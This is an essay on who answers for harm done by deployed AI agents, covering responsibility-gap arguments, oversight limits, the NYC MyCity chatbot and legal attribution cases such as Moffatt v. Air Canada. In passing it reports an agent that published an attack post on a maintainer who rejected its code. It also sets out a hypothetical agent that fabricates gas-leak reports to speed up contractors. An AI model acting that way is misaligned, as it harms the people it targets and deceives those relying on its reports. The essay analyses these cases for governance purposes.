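# Accountability for Deploying AI Agents and the Human Capacity to Oversee Them

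## What is handed over when an AI agent is deployed

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems without a person approving each step. Companies and individuals now use agents to write and run code, deal with customers, place orders, move money and prepare legal documents. Whoever deploys an agent hands over some of the decisions as well as the work, so when the agent does harm, it may be that nobody chose the harmful act or even saw it happen. Someone still has to answer for the harm, and it matters whether anyone could have supervised the work well enough to prevent it. Accountability and oversight are hard to settle separately, because it seems unfair to hold people accountable for work they could not check, and there is little point in checking work if nobody answers for the result.

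Definitions of an agent vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, acknowledges that there is no consensus and instead lists common features: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used stricter criteria to select 30 widely used products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. To be included, a system had to run with little supervision, break a broad goal into parts, change things in its environment and cope with loosely worded instructions. In practice, they looked for write access to a computer and at least three tool calls (requests from the model to run another program) without help.

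### Advising and acting

Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, use travel to show the difference between an agent and a tool that advises. A generative AI system can draft an itinerary, while an agent can also book it and keep it clear of other appointments. A traveller can discard a bad draft, but may not find out that an agent chose the wrong airport until after it has booked the trip. Chatbots often do harm when a person acts on their output, as Staufer and colleagues point out, whereas an agent can do harm directly. The person acting on a chatbot's output could catch some of its mistakes and be questioned afterwards. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that less supervision also leaves more room for an agent to misread what its user wanted.

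Delegation means giving an agent authority to decide and act within a stated scope. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation is more than dividing up a task, because it also assigns authority and responsibility, and therefore accountability for the outcome. Many systems that their owners call agentic do not meet this definition. In one of IMDA's case studies, Bank of Singapore uses agents to read clients' tax filings and property papers and draft a memo on where the clients' wealth came from. Staff check the memo and make every decision, so the bank has handed over much of the reading and drafting but very little authority.

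*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices and make a profit. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock reasonably well, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who pressed for them, and ended the month at a loss. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums were small, but the trial matters for supervision because the failure built up over many transactions, and someone who saw only one of the discounts might well have allowed it.

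### A landlord with 1,000 repair requests a day

The following example is invented, and so are all its figures. A large landlord deploys an agent to handle the 1,000 repair requests that arrive each day. The landlord bought the agent from a software vendor, and the agent runs on a laboratory's model. It ranks each request by urgency, answers the tenant and orders contractors for jobs of up to €5,000. It gets 5 requests in every 1,000 wrong, and each error damages a tenant's belongings, by €800 on average. A typical error is a leak that the agent ranks as routine and that soaks the furniture before anyone comes. The expected harm is therefore

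5 × €800 = €4,000 a day,

or about €1.46 million over a year of such days. That is an average, so some days will pass without damage and others will bring a flooded flat. The figure also leaves open whether tenants are worse off than before, since the staff who used to sort the requests presumably made mistakes as well.

A developer trains the model or builds the agent, so this case has two developers, the laboratory and the vendor. The deployer, here the landlord, is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its task and permissions. Users give the deployed agent its instructions. Most of the landlord's users are tenants, who control only the wording of their messages. Affected third parties take no part in an exchange with the agent but may be harmed by its outcome. For example, when a pipe bursts on the third floor, the tenant below may lose belongings because of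 messages between the agent and someone else.

One party can hold several of these roles. Anthropic was both developer and deployer of the vending machine in its offices, and the employees who haggled with it were users. The terms also vary between texts. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act calls developers "providers", separates providers of general-purpose models from providers of finished systems, and counts anyone who uses a system under their own authority as a deployer. IMDA adds the firms that supply platforms and tools.

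Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers generally have more technical expertise, that those further down the chain understand the setting, and that no provider can foresee every risk that appears once somebody connects the model to particular tools. For example, the provider does not know that some of the landlord's tenants write "drip" when water is coming through the light fitting, and the landlord cannot see why the model treats "drip" as minor. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, describes the result as a problem of "many hands", in which so many contributors shape the system that an injured person may be unable to prove that any one of them caused the harm.

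A deployer also cannot count on learning about an agent from public documents beforehand. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 products came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The index covered general-purpose products and public documents up to the end of 2025, so a vendor of repairs software may well tell a paying customer more, but the customer would have to ask. Nearly all the products ran on one of three model families (GPT, Claude or Gemini), so a weakness in one model could affect the customers of many vendors at once.

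### What the deployer chooses

The landlord influences the agent through its settings, not by changing the model. IMDA divides these settings into action-space, which is what the agent can access and do, and autonomy, which is how far it can choose how to do it. An agent with wide access can be easier to predict than one with modest access if the first must follow a strict script and the second can choose its own steps.

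Deployers probably give the goal too little thought. An agent told to "close requests quickly" would rank the same leak differently from one told to "protect tenants and their homes", and one told to save on contractors would push leaks down the queue. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that an agent stores an instruction without the purpose behind it and keeps running after the person who wrote it has moved on. It proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose in that owner's words, no more permissions than the purpose needs, and an expiry date. The register is modeled on the power of attorney, which gives control to a named person, in writing, within limits and revocably. The paper claims that control over today's agents has none of those four features. That is too sweeping, since several companies in IMDA's collection do write limits down, but it is true of the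 agent that one department switched on and forgot.

The landlord also gives the agent permission to rank, to answer and to order. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues for keeping such permissions separate, so that permission to compare products never includes permission to pay for one. The landlord could let the agent rank and answer while a person places the orders. Under IMDA's rule of thumb, staff should not pass on more authority than they hold, so a clerk who may sign for €500 cannot authorise an agent to spend €5,000. IMDA also prefers limits enforced by the surrounding software to limits written in the agent's instructions, because an agent can lose track of an instruction or an attacker can persuade the agent to ignore it. A payment system set to reject orders above €5,000 rejects them every time.

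That spending limit applies to each job, so without a daily limit the landlord has in principle authorised up to €5 million of orders a day. It also protects the landlord rather than the tenant, who bears the loss when the agent ranks a leak as routine and spends nothing.

The standard advice on data access is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, because an agent that can read sensitive records can also leak them. But to rank a power failure correctly, a landlord's agent needs to know if a tenant depends on an electric breathing machine. The landlord has to decide whether the task requires access to health notes, knowing that either a leak or a wrongly ranked power failure could hurt someone.

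Then there is the question of which steps wait for a person. IMDA suggests approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and whenever an agent does something out of the ordinary. Its nearest real parallel to the landlord is Dayos, a Singapore automation company that put an agent on its own IT support desk. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

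| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them without an engineer, subject to later sample audits |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

This is the company's own account, and it gives no error rates. Repairs would also be harder to sort. A password reset is easy to recognise, but the landlord's agent has to work out whether a damp patch is cosmetic or the first sign of a burst pipe. If it gets this wrong, the request goes to the wrong tier, and the approval step that should have caught the mistake never happens.

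Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from agents run by the company's customers. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The data cover one company's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude classified the calls, and nearly half of them were for software engineering.

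Even if the 0.8% is accurate, it is less reassuring than it looks because it counts only single actions. Tomašev and colleagues make the usual distinction between irreversible actions, such as trades, deletions and outgoing emails, and reversible ones, such as drafts, and want tighter control over the irreversible ones. Changing a leak from "urgent" to "routine" edits one database field, which anyone can reverse in a second, but the water damage in the meantime can't be reversed. When the landlord asks what it can undo, it has to consider the consequences of the agent's actions as well as the actions themselves.

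The last item handed over is the log. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for a record of each action, each handover between agents, the intermediate outputs and the relevant context, and for every running copy of an agent to have its own identity, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. *Who Can Say No?* also recommends recording who could have overruled the agent, and having the monitoring system write the record, never the agent itself. For the landlord, that means keeping the tenant's original message, the rank, the order if there was one, and the name of anyone who looked. Without those records, a tenant with ruined furniture and a landlord who denies fault can only guess at what went wrong.

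### Four words for four different things

People often conflate moral responsibility, accountability, liability and oversight. Suppose a tenant reports a dripping ceiling at nine in the evening, an AI agent ranks the report as routine, and overnight the ceiling collapses onto €800 worth of belongings.

Oversight means watching the agent's work with the power to stop or correct it. That was the night supervisor's job, but the request was one of hundreds and never reached her screen. Accountability means being obliged to give anyone entitled to ask an explanation of what was done, and to bear the consequences. The housing director approved the agent, so he must face the tenants' committee and may lose his post, although he was asleep at the time. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be punished for a harm. If the tenancy agreement promises payment for damage from late repairs, the company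 owes the €800, whoever was at fault. Moral responsibility for a harm means deserving blame for it. The person most likely to deserve blame is a product manager at the vendor, unknown to the tenants, who knew from testing that the agent underrates drips and sold it without a warning. If he had not known, it would be hard to name anyone who deserves blame, but the company would still owe the money.

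Practitioners report a similar split in real organisations. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators want responsibility to rest with the deployer, while practitioners say that deployers struggle to keep human oversight over every agent and every decision. IMDA holds both that deployers remain accountable and that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. These positions are compatible, since a company can be held accountable for actions it did not monitor, but naming an accountable person does not show whether anyone could have caught the error. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would at least have organisations assign accountability to particular roles beforehand, so that nobody has to look for a single decisive actor afterwards.

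The landlord's €4,000 a day raises three questions. The first is whether the landlord, the vendor, the laboratory or some combination of them should answer for it, which depends partly on whether the law treats the agent's act as the landlord's own. The second is whether people can oversee the work, since someone would have to find five bad rankings among a thousand before the water gets through. The third concerns the institutions around the landlord: courts, insurers, regulators and the professions. A tenant who is owed €800 needs a log that someone can obtain, an expert who can read it, and a court or insurer willing to handle a claim that small.

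## Moral responsibility for harm that nobody chose

Nobody at the landlord, the vendor or the laboratory wanted the tenant's ceiling to collapse, and perhaps nobody knew of the danger. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person for a harm. The person must have had enough control to avoid it, and must have known the relevant facts or been able to find them out. A driver whose brakes fail without warning is not to blame for the crash because he had no control, and a host who serves nuts to a guest who never mentioned an allergy is not to blame for the reaction because she did not know about the allergy.

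A responsibility gap is an alleged case in which an AI agent does harm and no human meets both conditions for moral responsibility, so blaming anyone would be unfair. If such cases are common, a company could escape blame by handing more of its decisions to agents.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, long before anyone deployed agents built on language models. His argument runs roughly as follows:

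1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone normally has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers when it works as described and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
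4. For some of its acts, therefore, nobody is responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift in an office tower adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. Matthias thinks society can't give up such machines, because simpler ones could not do the work, so it will have to deal with the responsibility gap.

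Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons at all, because fighting justly requires someone to answer for the deaths, and he found nobody who could fairly be blamed when a weapon picks a wrong target. He argued that the programmers may have warned of that risk, the commanding officer did not pick the target, and it makes no sense to punish a machine that cannot suffer.

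AI companies have an obvious interest in the argument that unpredictable models make responsibility harder to assign. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that companies now warn of this difficulty, after a series of incidents in which AI models hacked firms without their creators' knowledge.

### Does learned behaviour remove control?

Step 3 applies better to a lift that keeps learning than to many of today's agents. The model inside an agent usually stays fixed between releases, although the agent may store notes as it works and the laboratory may replace the model. The landlord could therefore test the agent on last month's requests before switching it on. He would learn much less from that test if the machine rewrote its own rules every week.

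A model can be hard to explain even when it no longer changes. According to Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud*, engineers generally cannot trace a learned system's behaviour to specific choices by its designer, and some of that behaviour may remain about as hard to explain as other people's. Employers have always faced this problem with their staff. A manager can't see what a clerk is thinking, but she still decides what the clerk may sign and who checks it. When an agent does the work instead, there is no longer a clerk to take some of the blame.

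So the landlord has little control over any single ranking but a lot over the conditions in which the agent ranks. A real case shows why control over the conditions matters. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* describes how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a programming library, rejected code that an agent had submitted. The agent then researched him and published a post attacking him. The person behind the agent later told Shambaugh anonymously that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. That is a poor excuse, because that person chose to let the agent publish posts that no human had read.

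According to the law firm Baker Botts, California's AB 316 prevents organisations from escaping responsibility in court by attributing a harm to the AI's autonomy.

### Is it enough to foresee the kind of harm?

Matthias recognized that a manufacturer might know how often its machines fail. In a footnote, he imagines knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but he argues that this doesn't help settle responsibility because it doesn't guarantee against errors. This seems to be the weakest point in his argument. The landlord expects about five bad rankings a day and knows what they look like. It just doesn't know which tenants they will affect. Similarly, if a haulage firm's schedules force its drivers to speed, the manager can't say which driver will crash or whom they will hit, but hardly anyone would excuse her for that reason.

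One difficulty with this reply is that foreseeability depends on how broadly "the kind of harm" is described. Every harm is foreseeable under a broad enough description, since everyone knows that software makes mistakes, and a narrow enough description would make any harm unforeseeable. A sensible test is whether someone could have worked out from the description what precaution to take. "Something may go wrong" fails this test, but "the agent underrates drips" passes because the landlord could have a person read every message that mentions water.

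In Matthias's example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the gallop, but anyone who sells a moving machine to families should expect collisions and can limit its speed.

Responsibility is harder to assign in other cases. Suppose the landlord's agent finds that contractors arrive sooner when an order mentions gas, so it starts adding false reports of gas leaks to its orders, and the gas company cuts off a whole block in January. The vendor might have known that agents sometimes find unwelcome shortcuts to a goal. The landlord might have had no reason to expect this and known of no precaution that would have caught it. The landlord may well be blameless the first time this happens, but not if it happens again.

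### Harm without blame

The most common reply to Matthias is to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it leaves the road, but we blame him for drinking before he drove. Similarly, we can ask whether the landlord was wrong to deploy the agent at that time and with those settings.

Tracing assigns blame only if the earlier choice was a bad one, and it may not have been. Suppose the landlord's staff used to get 8 of 1,000 daily requests wrong and the agent gets 5 wrong, so deploying it spares three tenants a day. If having a person read the messages about water would cheaply catch another three errors, the landlord deserves blame for leaving that step out. It does not obviously deserve blame for the remaining two, which no reasonable precaution would have caught. This leaves a real gap in blame, but those two tenants are in the same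 position as a tenant whose request a careful clerk misread.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that much of the dispute comes from treating responsibility as one thing. They put Matthias and Sparrow among the "fatalists", who look only at blame, and criticise "deflationists" for underrating what AI changes. In their view there are four gaps, which can occur separately:

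| What is missing | What it would look like at the landlord |
|---|---|
| Culpability: someone who deserves blame | Every person involved has a good excuse for the collapsed ceiling |
| Moral accountability: people who can explain their own actions | The repairs manager can't tell the tenant why her request waited |
| Public accountability: public bodies that can explain themselves to citizens | If the landlord is a city, officials refer the council to a private vendor |
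| Active responsibility: people who see and act on their duty to prevent harm | Engineers and managers watch response times and never ask about damage |

Only the first of these is Matthias's problem, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies produced it long before machine learning did. The other three are failures an organisation can often repair. A landlord who keeps a proper log can at least explain what happened, even if nobody deserves blame.

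A person can have a moral duty, as well as a legal one, to repair harm they don't deserve blame for. A guest who faints and breaks a lamp has done nothing wrong, but would normally offer to replace it. Matthias says that when a Mars vehicle falls into a hole through nobody's fault, society bears the cost collectively, for instance through taxes or insurance. That is easy to accept when a space agency loses its own vehicle. But in the landlord case, declaring that nobody is responsible leaves the tenant with the €800 loss unless some scheme exists to pay her.

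### Why the deployer should answer

A positive argument for making the landlord bear that loss is that it chose to run the risk, profits from running it, and could have reduced it. None of these conditions would be enough alone, and only the landlord meets all three. The tenant also made a choice when she rented the flat, and she benefits if repairs come sooner. A passing plumber could have prevented the damage, but he had no part in creating the risk.

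Invented figures show how the landlord's benefit matters. Suppose the agent saves the landlord €6,000 a day in wages and causes the expected €4,000 of damage. If the tenants bear the damage, the landlord gains €6,000 partly at their expense. If the landlord pays for it, the landlord still gains €2,000 and no tenant loses money. If the agent saved only €3,000, paying for the damage would push the landlord to improve it or stop using it, which seems right for a system that costs more than it saves.

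This supports a duty to explain and repair more firmly than it supports blame. It also depends on the landlord being able to do something about the risk. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) used an economic model of harm from false AI output and found that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. Their result is about incentives, and a tenant may deserve repair even if it changes nobody's behaviour.

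A deployer can be responsible for harm even when many people contributed to it. The laboratory trained the model on few examples of tenants who play down a leak, the vendor told the agent to avoid needless call-outs, and the landlord told it to close requests quickly. Each choice looks defensible by itself, but together they lead the agent to put reports of drips last. An article on AIhub warns that explaining a failure by the system's autonomy draws attention away from choices like these. The number of people involved can make a culprit hard to find, but it does much less to excuse the landlord, which put the parts together and is best placed to see how they work on its own tenants. Responsibility also doesn't have to shrink as more people share it, just as two lifeguards who both ignore a drowning swimmer are not each only half to blame.

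Not understanding how the model works does not excuse the landlord, which only needs to know how the agent performs on repair requests and can learn this by testing it on old ones. Similarly, a bus company can know that its brakes fail in the cold without understanding their metallurgy. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), makes a similar point that courts may infer fault when a driverless car runs a red light, without examining the data inside it. Ignorance excuses a deployer that could not reasonably have found out how its agent performs, but choosing not to check counts against it. The excuse is stronger when a vendor hides its own test results.

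Small deployers have a stronger complaint. Imagine a woman who lets four flats and pays €40 a month for the same agent. She can't negotiate the contract or see the vendor's tests, and the vendor may change the model overnight. She chose the agent and benefits from it, but she has far less power than the large landlord to limit the risk. Her lack of bargaining power matters less if she can check the agent's work, and with four flats she may get only one request a week, which she could easily read herself. It matters more if she uses an agent for something she can't judge, such as her tax return. Much of the blame for a defect should then shift to the vendor or the laboratory. Lior also thinks that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that those who deploy the models should bear a share if their choices contribute to the harm.

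### Blaming the nearest person

People who cannot accept a gap in responsibility may blame whoever was closest to the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) takes its name from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly in charge of a confusing aircraft, stalled it. They made serious mistakes, but explaining the crash only as pilot error leaves out how automation had shaped their skills and the situation they had to take over.

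Blaming the wrong person for a harm is the opposite error to the responsibility gap, in which nobody answers for it. The gap can also lead to this error. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that when people can find no proper target for their anger, their wish for a scapegoat may grow.

*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that allegedly led the health insurer UnitedHealth to deny care that physicians had approved. The plaintiffs allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Even if that is true, the reviewers may not be the right people to blame. That depends on whether they had the time, information and authority to disagree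 with the tool.

These reviewers, like anyone else, can be blamed only if they meet the two conditions of blame. In *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, Buddeberg argues that a "human in the loop" (a person who has to approve what the system proposes) can take responsibility for decisions only if they can understand the proposals, are familiar enough with how the system works, and can weigh the moral and legal side of each decision. The landlord's night supervisor met none of these conditions for the drip, which never reached her screen. If the landlord dismisses her for it, she becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure she had no chance to prevent. How often overseers meet these conditions in practice is an empirical question.

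### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, an article in the journal PNAS, claims that there is no point at which human responsibility drops out. Training always starts from an objective that a person specified, and people make further choices at every later stage. The article sorts these into five layers, here with the landlord's case added:

| Layer | Who chooses | The landlord's case |
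|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors, developer | The laboratory decides what training should reward |
| 1. Training and alignment | Developer | It selects data with few understated leaks |
| 2. Deployment | Provider, deployer | The vendor writes the instructions, and the landlord sets the limits |
| 3. Use | User | The tenant writes "drip" |
| 4. Care after deployment | User, operator | The landlord follows up complaints, or ignores them |

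At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the conduct is attributable to that party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of responsibility follows. More specific intent brings more responsibility. Hilbert treats a language model as a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of a one-sided die knows what it will show, and so bears more responsibility for the result than the maker of a fair die, who chose only the odds. But if damage follows whenever a fair die shows the same number five times in a row, its maker still knew that this would happen occasionally, and should have warned buyers or designed a safer die. (The chance in five rolls is about 0.08%. The article's 0.01% is the chance for one particular number.)

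The scheme helps find people whom an inquiry might overlook, especially at layers 0 and 1, far from the accident. It also corrects the habit of describing AI without mentioning the people who set its objectives. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) shows that the OECD's 2019 definition of AI referred to "human-defined objectives", that its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined", and that a UN panel's definition of July 2026 does not mention objectives.

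But an unbroken chain of choices doesn't close the responsibility gap by itself. Every bridge collapse can also be traced to human choices, yet some happen without anyone having done wrong. Hilbert accepts that the chain can become "attenuated", meaning that a choice may have only a faint connection to the harm. If the connection is faint at all five layers, nobody may deserve much blame, which is what worried Matthias. Whether someone is to blame depends mostly on whether they could have foreseen the harm, and that again raises the hard question of how broadly to describe it.

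Hilbert also draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their ends. But the landlord's wrong rankings are an unwanted side effect, not a means to anything, so responsibility for them has to rest on carelessness or on a duty to repair. Hilbert names four remaining practical problems: dividing shares among many contributors, proving fault inside an opaque model, dealing with harm that appears after deployment, and providing remedies fast enough. He discloses that he has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

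### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners with the city's rules. It only gave advice, so it was not an AI agent in the sense used here, but it clearly raises the problem of harm that nobody chose. The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that it told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal, with rare exceptions for the second. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* points out that nobody at City Hall wrote code telling the chatbot to give these answers.

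The city could hardly deny that it had foreseen this kind of error. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the site already carried a note that the chatbot might produce incorrect or harmful content. At a panel in March 2024, the commissioner for small businesses brought up an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit, and said "That can’t happen to government."

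The city lost whatever excuse it had on 29 March 2024, when the investigation made officials aware of some of the chatbot's wrong answers. They kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warnings. A city spokesperson told Engadget that the site marked it as a pilot and told users to double-check its responses and not to treat them as professional advice (*NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024). But when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon, *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

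A warning can shift some responsibility to users if they can act on it. Here the city had advertised trusted information drawn from more than 2,000 web pages, and a shopkeeper who had to check every answer against those pages would have gained little from asking the chatbot. The city could also have taken a better precaution at launch by restricting the questions the chatbot would answer, as it later seems to have done.

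The chatbot ran on Microsoft's platform, and a consultancy called Nuvalence worked on it with the city's small business department. For the MyCity portal as a whole, the city's technology office hired about 50 vendors, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The auditors could not get evidence that one contractor had delivered the detailed project plans the office had paid for, and they found that the chatbot still did not answer accurately or consistently. The office rejected all seven of their recommendations. Although many organizations were involved, this looks much more like a failure of public accountability than a shortage of people to blame, since the city chose the chatbot, presented it as its own and could have switched it off at any time.

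The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the investigation. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and proposed ending it to save about half a million dollars. No court ruled on its advice. If a café owner kept her staff's tips because the chatbot said she could, she still owes them the money, and she has a fair complaint against the city for the bad advice.

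## When an agent's act counts as the deployer's act

A tenant who wants her €800 back does not have to show that anyone deserves blame, but she does need someone to sue. She can't sue the AI agent because it has no legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, owe duties, make contracts and be a party in court. Even if she could sue it and won, it has no bank account to pay her from. She can instead sue the landlord's company, which has legal personality although it isn't human, and collect the money from its bank account.

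Courts therefore need a rule of attribution, under which an agent's act counts in law as the act of a person or company. Such a rule can work even if the agent is not a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a paper by Gervais and Nay separates an AI system's status from the attribution of its acts, and argues that attribution "can operate without status". Roman law had a similar rule for slaves, who had no legal personality. A master who authorised a slave's bargain had to honour it.

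Even if an AI agent's message to a tenant counts as the landlord's message, a court still has to decide whether the message was a binding promise, a careless statement or neither before it can decide who pays.

### Authority to make a contract

When one person (the agent) makes a contract on behalf of another (the principal), the contract binds the principal if the agent had actual or apparent authority to make it. Actual authority is what the principal gave the agent, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. For example, a shop that puts an assistant behind the till has to honour the ordinary sales he makes, even if the manager told him that morning to sell nothing, because the customers had no way of knowing about the instruction.

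These rules were made for people, whose actual authority as agents depends partly on what they reasonably believe the principal wants. Software probably doesn't have beliefs in the relevant sense. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit, who expect courts to ask instead whether the deployer authorised the agent's conduct. A court would probably look at the deployer's settings and instructions to decide what the deployer authorised, and at what the deployer showed outsiders to decide what they could reasonably believe about the agent's authority.

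Courts have long enforced contracts that people made through machines. An article in Solicitors Journal gives the example of *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), in which a driver contracted with the operator of an English car park through its automatic machine, and nobody suggested that the machine was a party to the contract.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. The landlord's agent fits this definition well. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped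 to make it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person whom the contract would bind. E-SIGN leaves it to other law to decide whether the action is attributable to that person.

The model law also lets an individual avoid the effect of some mistakes she makes when dealing with a company's electronic agent, such as when she types 100 instead of 10 and the system gives her no chance to correct it. It has no matching rule for a company whose own agent makes the mistake. The company must rely on the general law of mistake, which usually helps only if the other side knew, or should have known, that something was wrong.

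That raises the question of whose knowledge counts when software makes the deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Solicitors Journal also discusses, a failure in a cryptocurrency exchange's systems led trading programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. They could do this because the program was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output. This test would be much harder to apply to the landlord's agent, because no programmer wrote or foresaw its replies.

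A deployer or user also cannot give an agent authority that she doesn't have. According to PYMNTS, a US federal court issued a preliminary injunction in March 2026 against Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. Amazon had not given permission, and the court held that the customers' permission was not enough. The appeal was still pending in June.

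### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on attribution, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a chatbot that, like New York's, only gave advice. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that said the opposite.

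Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction on 17 November. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" and called this "a remarkable submission". The first phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, though people often attribute it to Air Canada. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

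Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes a financial loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and had no good reason to expect customers to check one part of its website against another. He awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

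The ruling is a weak precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented Air Canada. A few days after it came out, the legal academic Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The airline claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so a company that does produce such terms might succeed. Rivers also did not discuss how the airline had tested the chatbot. His reasoning on attribution is still persuasive, because it is hard to see why a company should be responsible for a wrong sentence on a web page but not for the same sentence from a chatbot on that page.

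### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English law would probably treat a case like Moffatt's in much the same way. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce, which is a LawTech UK initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice (Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026)). A team of barristers led by Matthew Lavy wrote the statement after a public consultation. Lavy told the Law Gazette that they had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be.

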